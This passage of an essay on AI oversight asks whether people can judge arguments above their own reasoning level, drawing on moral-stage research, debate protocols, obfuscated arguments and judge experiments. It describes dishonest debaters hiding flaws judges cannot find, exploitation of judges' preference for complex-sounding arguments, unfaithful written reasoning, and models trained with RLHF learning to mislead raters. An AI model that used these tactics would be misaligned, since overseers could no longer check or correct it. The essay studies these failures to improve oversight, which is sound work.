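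An argument can look well made even if the model that produced it does not understand it well. In *The Thin Line Between Comprehension and Persuasion in LLMs*, De Wynter and Yuan (2026) had models debate informally with people. The models kept up coherent debates and changed the minds of participants and audiences. When asked about the same debates, the models could not show that they understood how good an argument was or whether a claim had premises to support it. This is suggestive, but many persuasive people would also struggle to label the premises in a transcript. An early version of the study appeared in July 2025, so newer models may well do better.

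### From the text to the reasoning

When a person writes an order 11 argument, a rater normally concludes that the person can coordinate several variables. This is reasonable because few people have memorized an argument of that order for whatever question an interviewer asks. Even so, raters of human text have to watch for borrowed conclusions and mottos.

A language model has far more to borrow from. Geographers have written about the flood-wall argument for decades under the name "levee effect", so a model's training data probably includes many versions of it. The model could reproduce the variables, the links and the conclusion about the savings figure without working out any of them for this town. The text would deserve an 11, but the score would be very weak evidence of how the model produced it.

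We can find out more by changing the problem. Suppose the town bans all new building behind the wall. A model that has related the variables should withdraw the objection, because the number of houses will now stay the same and the council's figure is sound. If the model is repeating a familiar pattern, it may go on warning about new houses. Kasat and colleagues propose a similar test with pairs of dilemmas in which the most impressive-sounding answer goes with the wrong action.

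*Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025) tested something close to this in law, where models had to build later analyses on earlier ones. Every model spotted surface differences between two cases perfectly. Accuracy fell to 65–92% when they had to reason about the role a difference played in the argument, and to 11–34% when they had to combine everything to find all the significant differences. The models may have had trouble with the higher-order operation, but small errors could also have accumulated. Someone who judges each difference correctly 90% of the time will get ten in a row right only 35% of the time. These were also 2025 models, and current ones would probably do much better.

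This shows that a text's complexity score is poor evidence for or against a model's ability to reason at order 11 or 12. The score needs support from tasks where borrowed wording doesn't help. The results in *Species of Mind* do, however, count against any general claim that models only imitate.

### Does the origin of the text matter?

A good reply to these doubts is that overseers need to know how complex the text is, and don't need to settle whether the model reasoned. The councillor has to judge the argument in front of her, and it is equally hard to follow whether a hydrologist worked it out or a model copied it from a textbook. This reply also fits the Commons model, which assigns orders to tasks, because following an argument is a task for the reader.

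For the argument's side of the complexity gap, this seems right, and it removes the need to decide whether a language model "has" a stage. But it works only if the score measures the structure on the page. Raters who give credit for dense sentences and mentions of dignity misjudge the text as well as the model. If a rater gave an AI's motto a 12, the councillor would get a warning that the argument is above her level, when she needs to know that the motto contains hardly any argument.

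A second limit is that the text can be much simpler than the reasons for believing it. An AI might say, "The wall is unsafe. Our simulation predicts that it will fail." The councillor can follow both sentences, so the gap is zero or below, but she still doesn't know whether the simulation is any good. Kasat and colleagues cite research in which models' written reasoning often did not reflect what had produced their answers. A small gap therefore suggests that the judge can follow what the AI wrote, but it doesn't show whether she can check the conclusion.

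The origin of the text also matters again once someone asks a follow-up question. A person who reasoned out an order 11 argument can usually defend it at about that level, but a model that borrowed the argument might answer the first objection with a list of slogans, or with another borrowed argument of order 12. The opening statement's score would then be a poor guide to the rest of the debate, so a researcher would have to score every turn.

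### Would a score mean the same thing for both authors?

Treating complexity as a property of the text makes measurement invariance easier to define. With a personality test, it is unclear what a language model's true level ξ would be. With a text, ξ is how complexly the argument is organised, which can mean the same thing for human and machine authors. The remaining empirical question is whether raters give equal scores to equally complex texts from both.

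The nearest thing to evidence comes from Xiao and colleagues, who had Gemini rate each of the 20 answers separately. The imaginary people's answers were uniform, so a stage 4 character gave stage 4 answers to almost every item. Real people's answers varied more, and some people with an overall stage of 3 gave answers to certain items that looked more like stage 4. If AI arguments are similarly uniform, comparing average scores instead of highest scores could create a gap by itself. If half of a person's arguments are at order 10 and half at order 11, while all of an AI's are at order 11, their highest scores are equal but the AI's average is half an order higher.

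Xiao and colleagues do not calculate a gap between people and machines, but their results allow a crude estimate. Model raters gave the leading models an average of 3.97 and the human participants 3.44, a difference of about half a stage. Human raters gave the same participants an average of 3.62, and using that figure shrinks the difference by about a third. It is unknown how much of the rest is due to the models' longer and more polished answers, because no human rater scored them.

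Model raters might also simply prefer model text. Inoshita and colleagues cite Bevilacqua and colleagues (2025), who found that language models scoring essays tend to rate AI-written text above human text. Inoshita and colleagues' own results look like an example. GPT-4.1-mini, which had written some of the AI essays, was told to ignore fluency and style, yet it gave the AI essays an average of 0.998 out of 1 for coherence and logic and the schoolchildren's essays 0.609. But the children's essays may really have contained more contradictions and leaps in logic, so the size of any unfair preference is unknown.

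To isolate a preference for machine text, we need to compare model raters with human raters on both kinds of text. Xiao and colleagues' first two experiments allow a rough comparison for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the machine-written tests for imaginary people, the human raters' label was half a stage above the intended one in 13 of 46 cases and half a stage below it in 3, so it averaged 0.11 of a stage above the intended one. The two models always gave the intended label, so they scored these tests 0.11 of a stage lower than the human raters did. They scored real people's text 0.18 of a stage lower. Relative to human raters, the models therefore favoured the machine-written tests by only 0.07 of a stage.

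That is close to zero, and it may be an overestimate. For the imaginary people, the human label was the lower of two ratings, so the raters' usual scores were higher than the calculation assumes. But Gemini was playing characters and was told to write plainly, so the result could be quite different for a model arguing in its own style to win a debate.

One correction is unlikely to suit all AI text. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports that models hedged less than human persuaders and expressed more conviction, while *Argument Collapse* reports that models often reuse hedged, general points. Both findings can be true because the models had different tasks. If hedges and expressions of certainty affect raters, the offset α in the scoring equation will change with the model and the prompt.

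Researchers could estimate the offset for one model and one prompt by having the model rewrite human arguments in its own style while keeping every step. The two versions of each argument would go to different human raters, none of whom would know about the rewriting. If a single score has a standard error of 0.43 of an order, as Dawson's less favourable agreement figures imply, the difference between two versions has a standard error of about 0.6. With a hundred pairs, researchers could estimate the average offset to within about 0.12 of an order, precisely enough to show whether it could account for a measured gap of half an order.

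## Can people judge reasoning above their own level?

People often catch mistakes in work they could not have done themselves. For example, a passenger who can't fly a plane can tell that it has landed at the wrong airport. So it isn't safe to assume that people make more mistakes about arguments that score above their own level. If they don't, even perfectly accurate complexity scores would not be useful to an overseer.

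### Preferring an argument without being able to restate it

Psychologists studying Kohlberg's stages of moral reasoning tested a version of this question from the late 1960s on. They assessed each person's own stage, then showed the person reasons typical of other stages. For example, the dilemma might be whether a man should steal a drug his wife needs to survive. A Stage 3 reason might appeal to what the people close to him expect of a good husband, and a Stage 4 reason to what would happen to society if everyone broke the law when it suited them. The researchers tested comprehension by asking people to restate a reason in their own words, and preference by asking them to rate or compare the reasons.

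In *Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task*, Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden (2001) report the general pattern that people preferred reasoning from stages above their own and rejected reasoning from stages below, but could accurately restate reasons from no more than one stage above. Someone at Stage 3 might therefore prefer a Stage 5 reason without being able to restate it accurately.

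Nisan and Koriat (1989) cite an early experiment by Rest, Turiel and Kohlberg (1969) to support the idea that people have an internal standard for comparing moral arguments, and that this standard matches Kohlberg's order of stages. Rest's 1973 study gave weaker support. In one part of it, 47 people ranked reasons from all six of Kohlberg's original stages, with no clear positive result. Boom and colleagues attribute this to the small sample, although a strong tendency would probably have shown up even in 47 people.

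Walker, de Vries and Bichard designed a more careful test in 1984. They used Kohlberg's interview to establish each person's stage, and criteria from its scoring manual to find the highest stage at which the person understood other people's reasons. Participants then chose between pairs of statements drawn from five stages, more than earlier experiments had used. Those experiments also had not ruled out that people were responding to more difficult language. Walker's team controlled for language difficulty and still found that people valued the higher-stage statements more.

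Boom and colleagues find it puzzling that people can restate reasons from a stage they haven't reached. One possible explanation is that people usually reason across two neighbouring levels, so a stage above their usual one may still be within their range.

It is dangerous for judges to prefer arguments they can't restate. Complexity doesn't indicate whether an argument is true, so a judge who favors the argument that sounds more advanced could choose the wrong side without knowing why. Training that rewards AI debaters only for winning could teach them to exploit this preference.

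### Where people's rankings break down

Boom and colleagues also ran a much larger test of their own, with 553 Dutch university students and 196 Russian high-school students. Participants sorted nine statements about a dilemma from "simplistic" to "wise", and did this three times. The statements came from Kohlberg's manual and ranged from Stage 1 to Stage 5 in half-stages. All nine in a set argued for the same action, so participants couldn't rank them by whether they agreed with the conclusion. The researchers also kept each set's statements roughly equal in length, and sentence complexity did not rise significantly with stage.

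To estimate people's own stages, they used a questionnaire that asks which ready-made answers are close to the ones a person would give. People with higher scores sorted the statements more as Kohlberg would have:

| Own stage on the questionnaire | People | Average correlation with Kohlberg's order | Pairs in Kohlberg's order (rough conversion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between 2 and 3 | 45 | .33 | 61% |
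| 3 | 234 | .48 | 67% |
| Between 3 and 4 | 163 | .62 | 72% |

Random sorting would get half the pairs right, so even the best group was far from perfect. The mistakes were mostly among the higher stages. The high-school students, whose scores averaged about 2.9, generally ordered the statements correctly up to Stage 3 and treated everything above it as about equally wise. The university students who took the questionnaire averaged about 3.3. They could order the main stages up to Stage 4 but did not reliably place Stage 5 above it. In both groups, rankings broke down at people's own stage or a little above it.

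Commons and Richards, in *Four Postformal Stages*, match Kohlberg's Stage 4 to the systematic order (order 11) and Stage 5 to the metasystematic order (order 12). If they are right, the university students had trouble telling apart the two orders where overseers are most likely to need help. But Boom and colleagues can't completely rule out another explanation. Nicholas Emler and his co-workers have argued that Stages 4 and 5 differ politically, with conservatives favouring one and liberals the other. In that case, the students may have understood both kinds of reason and disagreed about which was wiser.

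These results look less encouraging than those of the restatement experiments, in which people could restate arguments one stage above their own. The difference may lie in how researchers measured a person's own stage. In Kohlberg's interview, people have to produce reasons themselves. In Boom's questionnaire, they had to recognise reasons, so their measured stage may already have reflected some that they could understand but not produce.

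The evidence is also weaker for individuals than for groups. Only 2 of the 749 participants ranked the stages identically in all three sets. Epstein gave the Defining Issues Test to 234 people in three age groups and found no clear evidence that the stages have a specific order. The adults in that sample were more representative than those in an earlier study that had found an order. The analysis of 55,319 cases of the same test did support the order, so the overall tendency is probably real, but it would be a poor basis for predicting how one judge will respond to one argument.

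A bigger limitation for oversight is that these experiments tested whether people recognised better reasoning about moral dilemmas, which have no agreed answers. They didn't test whether people could tell a sound argument from a flawed one at the same stage, as a debate judge often has to.

### Writing an argument and checking it

The developmental scales score the reasoning people produce. Judging someone else's argument can be a very different task, or several different tasks. The councillor deciding on the flood wall might think of the objection about new houses herself, restate it after someone else has made it, find a flaw in it, or check its conclusion in another way.

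Thinking of the objection is probably the hardest of these. Commons and Richards argue that making an innovation is much harder than learning about it afterwards. They also think that finding a question adds a whole order of complexity over solving a problem someone else has posed. If so, a councillor might never wonder whether the number of houses could change, yet still be able to work out the consequences once an opponent asked her. Commons and Richards don't measure the size of this effect, so "a whole order" is best read as a prediction of their theory.

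How hard it is to find a flaw in an argument depends on where the flaw is. Suppose insurers don't charge less where floods are rare. The councillor can discover this by phoning an insurer, and she needs to understand only that one link, which takes order 10 reasoning at most. If instead every link is true, but the argument goes wrong because it counts the damage to new houses twice, once under flood damage and once under insurance costs, she has to see how the links fit together, which takes order 11 reasoning.

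She might also be able to check the conclusion without following the argument. If a dozen similar towns have built walls, she could compare their flood losses before and after construction. The comparison would have problems, such as a run of dry years, but she would not need to understand why people build houses behind walls.

The Commons model assigns orders to tasks, so each of these tasks has its own order. The complexity gap uses the order of the argument, so it may overstate the difficulty when an easier check is available. It may also overstate the difficulty because the judge's score understates their ability. Lectica's *MindLog™ Scores & Growth Charts* warns that some skills don't involve knowledge people can readily put into words, and that highly skilled musicians or artists may struggle to explain their work. An experienced builder might likewise see at once that a wall would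 fail, yet write an explanation that scored 9.

### A hard problem with an easy check

Mathematics has a recent and extreme example of an answer that is hard to find and easy to check. On July 20, 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a well-known problem in algebra. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the result with a proof checker in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*. They report that Alpöge credited the AI system Claude Fable with work that led to the counterexample.

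The conjecture is about functions that turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The *Jacobian determinant* of such a function describes how it stretches space near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the function must be reversible, so that no two inputs give the same output. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, writes out a function of three variables for which this is false:

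$$F(x,y,z)=\begin{pmatrix}(1+xy)^3z+y^2(1+xy)(4+3xy)\\[2pt] y+3x(1+xy)^2z+3xy^2(4+3xy)\\[2pt] 2x-3x^2y-x^3z\end{pmatrix}$$

Anyone who can do fractions can check that this function isn't reversible. At the input (0, 0, −1/4), every term disappears except the z in the top line, so the output is (−1/4, 0, 0). At the input (1, −3/2, 13/2), the three lines are

$$-\tfrac{13}{16}+\tfrac{9}{16}=-\tfrac14,\qquad -\tfrac32+\tfrac{39}{8}-\tfrac{27}{8}=0,\qquad 2+\tfrac92-\tfrac{13}{2}=0$$

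Two different inputs give the same output, so the output doesn't determine the input. The rest of the check is to calculate the determinant, which is −2 everywhere. That takes some calculus but no ingenuity, and Tao calls the whole check "an extremely quick verification".

A brute-force search would have been very unlikely to find the function. The function contains terms of degree seven, so its determinant could have had terms of degree up to 18. Tao calculates that 1,329 coefficients had to cancel for the determinant to be constant, whereas a general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

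The check also shows almost nothing about why the function works. Tao writes that, presented like this, the construction looks like "a massive miracle", and he spends the rest of the article on a geometric explanation that relies on fewer apparent coincidences. A reader who couldn't follow that explanation at all could still be certain that the conjecture is false in three dimensions. (It remains open in two.) The measured gap between the explanation's complexity and the reader's ability might be large, but it would not predict a wrong verdict.

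Few of the arguments that overseers face can be checked this way. An overseer can't settle whether people will build behind the flood wall by substituting numbers into the case against it. Even when an answer is easy to check, a judge who lacks understanding may not know whether it is the answer they need. The mathematician Henry Cohn (2026) argues in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that in research generally, "understanding and utility are inseparable", because people who lack crucial understanding cannot work out what they need to know. For instance, the councillor could hire an accountant to check the council's savings figure, and every sum might be correct, but the figure would still mislead her because it leaves out the new houses.

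### Judging a simpler argument instead

As Halford feared, a judge who can't follow an argument may simplify it without noticing. Commons, Richards and Kuhn (1982) recorded clear examples in *Systematic and Metasystematic Reasoning*. They gave 110 students four short stories, each of which ranked three things and their combinations. In three of the stories, a gambler ranks casino chips, a diner ranks dishes, and a jeweller weighs pieces of broken gold. They asked the students which stories were most alike and told them to consider only the order of the things.

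The gambler's preferences and the jeweller's weights follow the same underlying rules. The diner's preferences don't, because they are circular. The diner prefers curry and bread to rice and bread, rice and bread to curry and rice, and curry and rice to curry and bread.

One low-scoring student copied out many of the individual rankings, then grouped the gambler, the diner and a politician together because they were expressing opinions, while the jeweller was dealing with facts. The student had been asked to compare the rankings, and this answer, though true, would have suited a question about the subject matter. Another student, who scored at the formal order, did compare the rankings, but only piece by piece. This student noticed that the diner and the politician each preferred three things to two and two to one, and that each had one choice they couldn't settle, so the student paired them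 and missed the circle.

A student who scored at the metasystematic order found the contradiction in the diner's preferences, read the story at least five times looking for a mistake, and finally decided that the diner must be confused. The two students with lower scores recorded no such difficulty. These are only three answers, picked to illustrate the scoring, but they suggest that a judge's confidence could be a poor sign of understanding, because someone who has simplified an argument has removed the part that would have confused them.

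Counting correct verdicts wouldn't reliably reveal the substitution either. If the flood wall's savings were large enough to remain despite the extra houses, the councillor would have voted correctly for a bad reason and might vote wrongly next time. Asking her to restate the argument would be more informative. If she were asked what the objection implied for the savings figure and said it had no effect, her answer would show that she had judged a different argument.

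### How many adults reason at each order?

How often judges face arguments above their own level depends on how adults are distributed across the orders, and the evidence on this is poor. Commons and Richards estimate that only 20% of the US population can reason at the systematic order without support. They also suggest that almost all professors at top research universities reason at the metasystematic order in their own line of work. Lectica estimates that the vast majority of adults score between 1000 and 1130 on its scale (level 10 and the beginning of level 11). The highest score it has recorded is 1375, for a philosophical text. Neither source describes a sample behind its estimate.

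By Lectica's very rough benchmarks, final-year college coursework requires scores of 1110 to 1250, so most of that range is above most adults' scores. Lectica also reports that writers who use grammar checkers or other AI tools often get scores with unusually wide margins, because the text contains a second "voice". A judge's score is therefore meaningful only if the judge wrote the text without such help.

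The 1982 study has actual counts:

| Order | 39 undergraduates | 71 graduate students |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 9 (23%) | 4 (6%) |
| Formal | 23 (59%) | 19 (27%) |
| Systematic | 5 (13%) | 21 (30%) |
| Metasystematic | 2 (5%) | 27 (38%) |

These students were volunteers from private universities in the north-eastern United States, and they were far from typical. Of the 73 who also took a standard test of Piaget's formal reasoning, 64 (88%) passed, whereas research with Piaget's tests has generally found that only about a third of adolescents and young adults reach full formal reasoning. The task also involved symbols and abstract rankings, which probably suited students with mathematical training.

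The scores were fairly rough. Pairs of raters agreed on the level of 76% and 62% of the answers they both scored, and 10 of the 27 graduate students who scored as metasystematic showed only the first signs of such reasoning. When 41 graduate students took the test again, 16 scored higher and 5 scored lower, so a single attempt may understate what someone can do.

Only 18% of these undergraduates reached the systematic order or above. This is odd, because Commons and Richards estimate 20% for the whole country, and students at private universities should do better than average. Either the national estimate is too high, or the four stories are harder than the everyday problems Commons and Richards had in mind.

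By these counts, the share of students who could follow an argument depends heavily on whether people can follow reasoning one order above their own. If people can follow only the orders they can produce, 18% of the undergraduates and 68% of the graduate students could follow an order 11 argument, such as the objection about new houses. If people can follow one order higher, as the restatement experiments with moral stages suggest, those figures rise to 77% and 94%. For an order 12 argument, they would rise from 5% to 18% of the undergraduates and from 38% to 68% of the graduate students.

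## What do debate and oversight experiments show about weaker judges?

Debate is meant for judges who could not have produced the arguments they hear, so it looks like a natural remedy for a complexity gap. Irving and colleagues picture all possible arguments about a question as a tree, in which each claim branches into possible objections and each objection into possible replies. Fully justifying an answer may require the whole tree, which could be far too big to read. A debate follows only one path through it, but if both debaters make their strongest move at every turn, the side that wins is probably the one the whole tree supports.

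### How one path can stand for the whole tree

Irving and colleagues use the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice claims that there are 78,500 primes below a million (there are 78,498), and the judge has no time to count them. Alice has to say how many there are in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of those figures must be wrong too, and her opponent, Bob, points to it. She then has to split that half, and after about 20 rounds they are arguing over whether one number is prime. The judge can check that, and needs nothing harder than addition to follow the debate to that point.

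More formally, let H be a judge who sees a question *q* and the debaters' statements, and returns 1 to accept Alice's answer. If Alice makes one statement *x* and Bob makes one reply *y*, Alice can be sure of winning when

$$\exists x\;\forall y:\; H(q,x,y)=1$$

This means she has a statement the judge will accept whatever Bob replies. A judge who works alone and can do only quick calculations can answer only questions that quick calculations settle. With one debater, the judge can also answer questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check. Irving and colleagues prove that with enough turns, the same judge can decide any question in PSPACE, a much larger class containing the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never gets a small step wrong.

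Prime counting suits this method because the counts for the two halves add up to the total. Irving and colleagues say that zooming in on one consideration works perfectly when the considerations combine by a simple operation like addition, but may not give the right answer in general. The case against the flood wall is harder to split, because a mistake in how its links fit together would not show up in any single link. Debate can therefore remove much of the horizontal complexity, but it may not lower the order of the step that matters.

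### A flaw that nobody can find

A dishonest debater can also win with an argument in which every step is simple. Suppose Alice argues that 8,633 is prime. A number that isn't prime must have a factor no larger than its square root, which here is just under 93. So she claims that there are no factors from 2 to 92, and splits that claim up:

- 8,633 has no factor from 2 to 92.
  - It has no factor from 2 to 46.
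    - It has none from 2 to 23.
    - It has none from 24 to 46.
  - It has no factor from 47 to 92.
    - It has none from 47 to 69.
    - It has none from 70 to 92.

Bob knows from a test that doesn't involve searching for factors that she is wrong. If 8,633 were prime, dividing 2⁸⁶³² by it would leave a remainder of 1, but the remainder is 7,020. One of the four ranges at the bottom must therefore contain a factor, though the test doesn't show which one.

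With such a small number, Bob could find the factor by trial and error (8,633 is 89 × 97). With a 617-digit number, tests of this kind are still quick, but no publicly known method could find the factor in a reasonable time. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either. If she splits her claim into a thousand ranges and Bob challenges one at random, he will almost certainly pick a true claim, and the judge will see Alice proved right.

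Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, call this the *obfuscated arguments* problem. They illustrate it with a 617-digit number but doubt that this example would defeat debate, because an honest debater could explain why finding factors is so much harder than testing for them. They took the problem seriously because of their experiments with human debaters and judges. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build such an argument for every physics question they were studying, including one about icebergs.

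A debater defending a wrong answer picks a related claim that would support it and has about a 50% chance of being true, then defends that claim the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

Honest arguments looked much the same. Barnes and Christiano show two honest trees that already had more than 20 claims, with much of the argument still to come. They say the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a claim to favour the honest side. If an argument needs 30 claims to be true, and the judge is 99% sure of each with independent doubts, the judge should be only 74% sure of the conclusion. At 96% per claim, that falls to 29%.

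A complexity score would not reveal this problem. A judge who reasons at order 10 can follow every claim in a chain of order 10 claims, so the gap is zero, but the judge still can't tell whether the argument is sound. Barnes and Christiano explain that experts have concepts that keep their arguments short, and that an argument a layperson can follow without those concepts may be enormously long. Making each step simple enough for the judge can therefore create an argument in which a flaw is hard to find.

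### Putting a price on doubt

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, reply with a form of debate that doesn't require Bob to find the flaw. Alice, the *prover*, still splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the *estimator*, only has to give each one a probability. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim. In the last round, a person judges a claim simple enough to check.

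In the prime example, Bob can say that each of the four ranges has a 75% chance of containing no factor. Suppose Alice picks a range and says that 75% is too low. If the range has no factor, she gains 0.25, the difference between 1 and Bob's probability. If it has one, she loses 0.75. When she can't tell the ranges apart either, her average gain is

$$\tfrac{3}{4}\times 0.25-\tfrac{1}{4}\times 0.75=0$$

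Alice can no longer benefit from a flaw that nobody can find. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can roughly ensure this against any dishonest prover, on average over many questions, with not much more computation than the prover uses. But the computation Bob needs rises steeply with the number of subclaims in each split. It includes a factor of 4,096 for four subclaims and more than a billion for ten, so Alice has to split her claims into a few parts at a time.

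The drawback is that some correct arguments now lose. Bob can defeat an honest argument by casting a little doubt on many subclaims, so Alice needs an argument that tolerates small doubts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call an argument *ρ-stable* if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the probability that the conclusion changes is at most ρε. For example, suppose an argument claims that most studies of a drug find that it works, and two-thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to change the conclusion, so ρ is 4. An argument that needs all 30 of its claims to be true has a ρ of 30.

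The honest prover's guaranteed average reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), where *d* is the number of levels of splitting. With two levels, that is 1/64 for the drug argument but 1/27,000 if every split needs 30 claims, which seems a very weak signal to train on. (The current version of the proof dates from July 2026. An earlier one contained an error in the definition of stability, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues found and fixed.)

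The more basic difficulty for a judge with a complexity gap is combining the subclaims. In the mathematics, a program works out whether the subclaims settle the larger claim, and the person judges only the simplest claims. The councillor has no such program for flood walls, so she has to see for herself that more houses change the savings figure. Barnes and Christiano's rules let debaters argue about this step too, by debating which answer is better given all the subclaims, but somebody still has to judge it.

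### Judges who hadn't read the story

The first experiments gave debaters information that the judge didn't have. Irving and colleagues used an image classifier as the judge and gave it only six pixels of each handwritten digit. The classifier identified 59.4% of the digits correctly without debate and 88.9% when two debaters, one honest and one lying, took turns choosing which pixels to reveal.

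*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar experiment with people. The debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, read a science fiction story and argued for different answers to a hard question about it. The judges, who had not read the story, could see only the debaters' arguments and their short quotations, which amounted to less than 2% of an average story per round. In the comparison condition, *consultancy*, the judge talked to a single expert, who had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. When GPT-4 replaced the human experts, judges did equally well in debate and consultancy.

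In 46% of the judges' mistakes in the human debates, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence. In 33%, the judge had stopped too soon, either after one round or right after changing their mind. Neither suggests that the judges couldn't follow what they read. But they may have been better judges than most, since they were articulate people from a university who took part repeatedly and got feedback after each debate.

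*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used the same kind of hidden text with language models as debaters. Debate helped both human judges and weaker models, and making the debaters more persuasive helped them further. But *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that the advantage shrank when the judge could read the passage too. Part of the benefit in these studies therefore came from debaters finding the right quotation. The councillor's problem is different because she already has all the facts.

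### Judges who didn't know the subject

In later studies, people judged claims on subjects they knew little about or held firm opinions on. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. GPT-4o used reference sources to argue over factual claims about the disease. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy. Consultancy did the most harm when judges began with the right answer and the consultant argued for the wrong one. Only 49.3% of those judges kept the right answer.

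These judges lacked knowledge, and some also held mistaken beliefs. Carro's team studied the same problem with less familiar subjects, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Their main result was the rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. The five experiments involved 507 people. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters, who each had three turns of up to 100 words. The team chose judges so that about half began with a false general belief about the topic, which helps explain why accuracy started below 50%.

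The evidence that accuracy improved is stronger than the evidence that it ended above chance. The percentages are consistent with 38 and 53 correct answers from 92 people, and 53 out of 92 is not reliably better than guessing. In a second group, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after people read the debates, and discussing them with others did not raise it further. Combining judges' separate votes worked better than discussion, and votes weighted by confidence reached 65.3%. Carro and colleagues say that the task was structurally simple and that its difficulty came from specialised content, not multi-step reasoning.

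*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reports the least encouraging result. 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban (an invented language). For each question, they saw GPT-4's answer, knowing that it was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half also got a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research. They scored 73%, and those without the list scored 74%. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, so participants would have done about as well by copying its answers without doing any research.

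The research even made people more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers. Many participants looked for something that contradicted the answer, found nothing, and took that as support. One who struggled with a legal question wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided". Part of the problem was the quality of GPT-4's suggestions. For the questions it got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggestions were likely to lead a layperson towards the right answer.

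Recchia and colleagues also re-examined the sandwiching experiments by Bowman's team, in which people using a chatbot outperformed both people alone and the chatbot alone. On factual exam questions, participants who answered correctly had sent the chatbot fewer messages (4.5 on average, against 5.6). One would expect this if people answered the questions they knew and accepted the chatbot's answers to the rest. That strategy raises scores without anyone evaluating an argument, and it doesn't help an overseer supervise a model that knows more than they do about everything.

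The debate results are also open to question, because a consultant who has to argue for the wrong answer half the time is easy to beat. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges using an oversight method did better than judges who just consulted a frontier model that was free to give its own answer. They didn't test full debates, but in a preliminary experiment, people who saw one argument for each side scored 73%, compared with 69% for people who only chatted with the model and 75% for the model alone.

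### Judges who could see the whole problem

None of these studies isolates weak reasoning ability, the only kind of weakness that resembles a complexity gap. No published experiment appears to have given people all the relevant facts and then tested how well they judged arguments too complex for them. The closest evidence comes from language models judging other language models.

Elasky and colleagues tested judges on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. The judge saw the whole problem and a stronger model's answer, then decided whether the answer was right. In debate, another copy of the stronger model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree with the answer. In consultancy, the comparison condition, the stronger model defended its own answer without a critic. The score averages the judge's accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong ones, so a judge that approves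 everything does badly.

| Stronger model | Judge | Stronger model solves | Judge solves | Change in score with debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B (code) | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B (code) | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B (code) | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (logic) | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Opus 4.6 (logic) | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

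The size of the gap in ability doesn't explain the results. In the first two rows, the stronger model solves about 9 percentage points more problems than the judge, yet debate helped one judge a great deal and the other hardly at all. (With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first row was 7.3 points.) Elasky and colleagues found that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's objection. In the two pairs where debate failed, judges checked the answer much less often once a critic had responded, and treated its disagreement as testimony to summarise. This explanation is promising but needs more testing, because it rests on only five pairs.

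If this finding holds for people, a judge's habits matter as well as their level. A single critique provided almost all of the benefit, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. A good critic can also supply an easy check, such as an input that makes a program fail. An objection to the flood wall can't come with a test like that, so the result may not extend to the councillor's decision.

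Results from other experiments with model judges conflict on how well debate works when the gap is large. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) reports that weak judges did slightly better with a consultant than with debaters when the consultant was right, but much worse when it was wrong. Carro and colleagues take its results to suggest that debate works best when the judge is weaker than the debaters, but not too much weaker. They call this interpretation tentative because they didn't vary the gap directly. Their own human judges, who were presumably furthest behind the debaters, still benefited from debate.

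The best oversight format may depend on the judge. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), two models worked through their disagreement step by step towards a consensus. This beat debate by 6.3% for the weakest judge but did 3.7% and 2.8% worse for the stronger ones. The paper suggests that a weak judge finds it easier to check an agreed line of reasoning than to choose between two sophisticated opponents. However, the comparison used only one pair of models, and two models can agree on a mistake.

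### When training rewards approval

In the experiments above, the systems had not learned from their judges' mistakes, but systems trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback can. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) compared people's verdicts on a model's answers with the correct answers, before and after this training. The model got no better at its tasks, but people approved its wrong answers more often.

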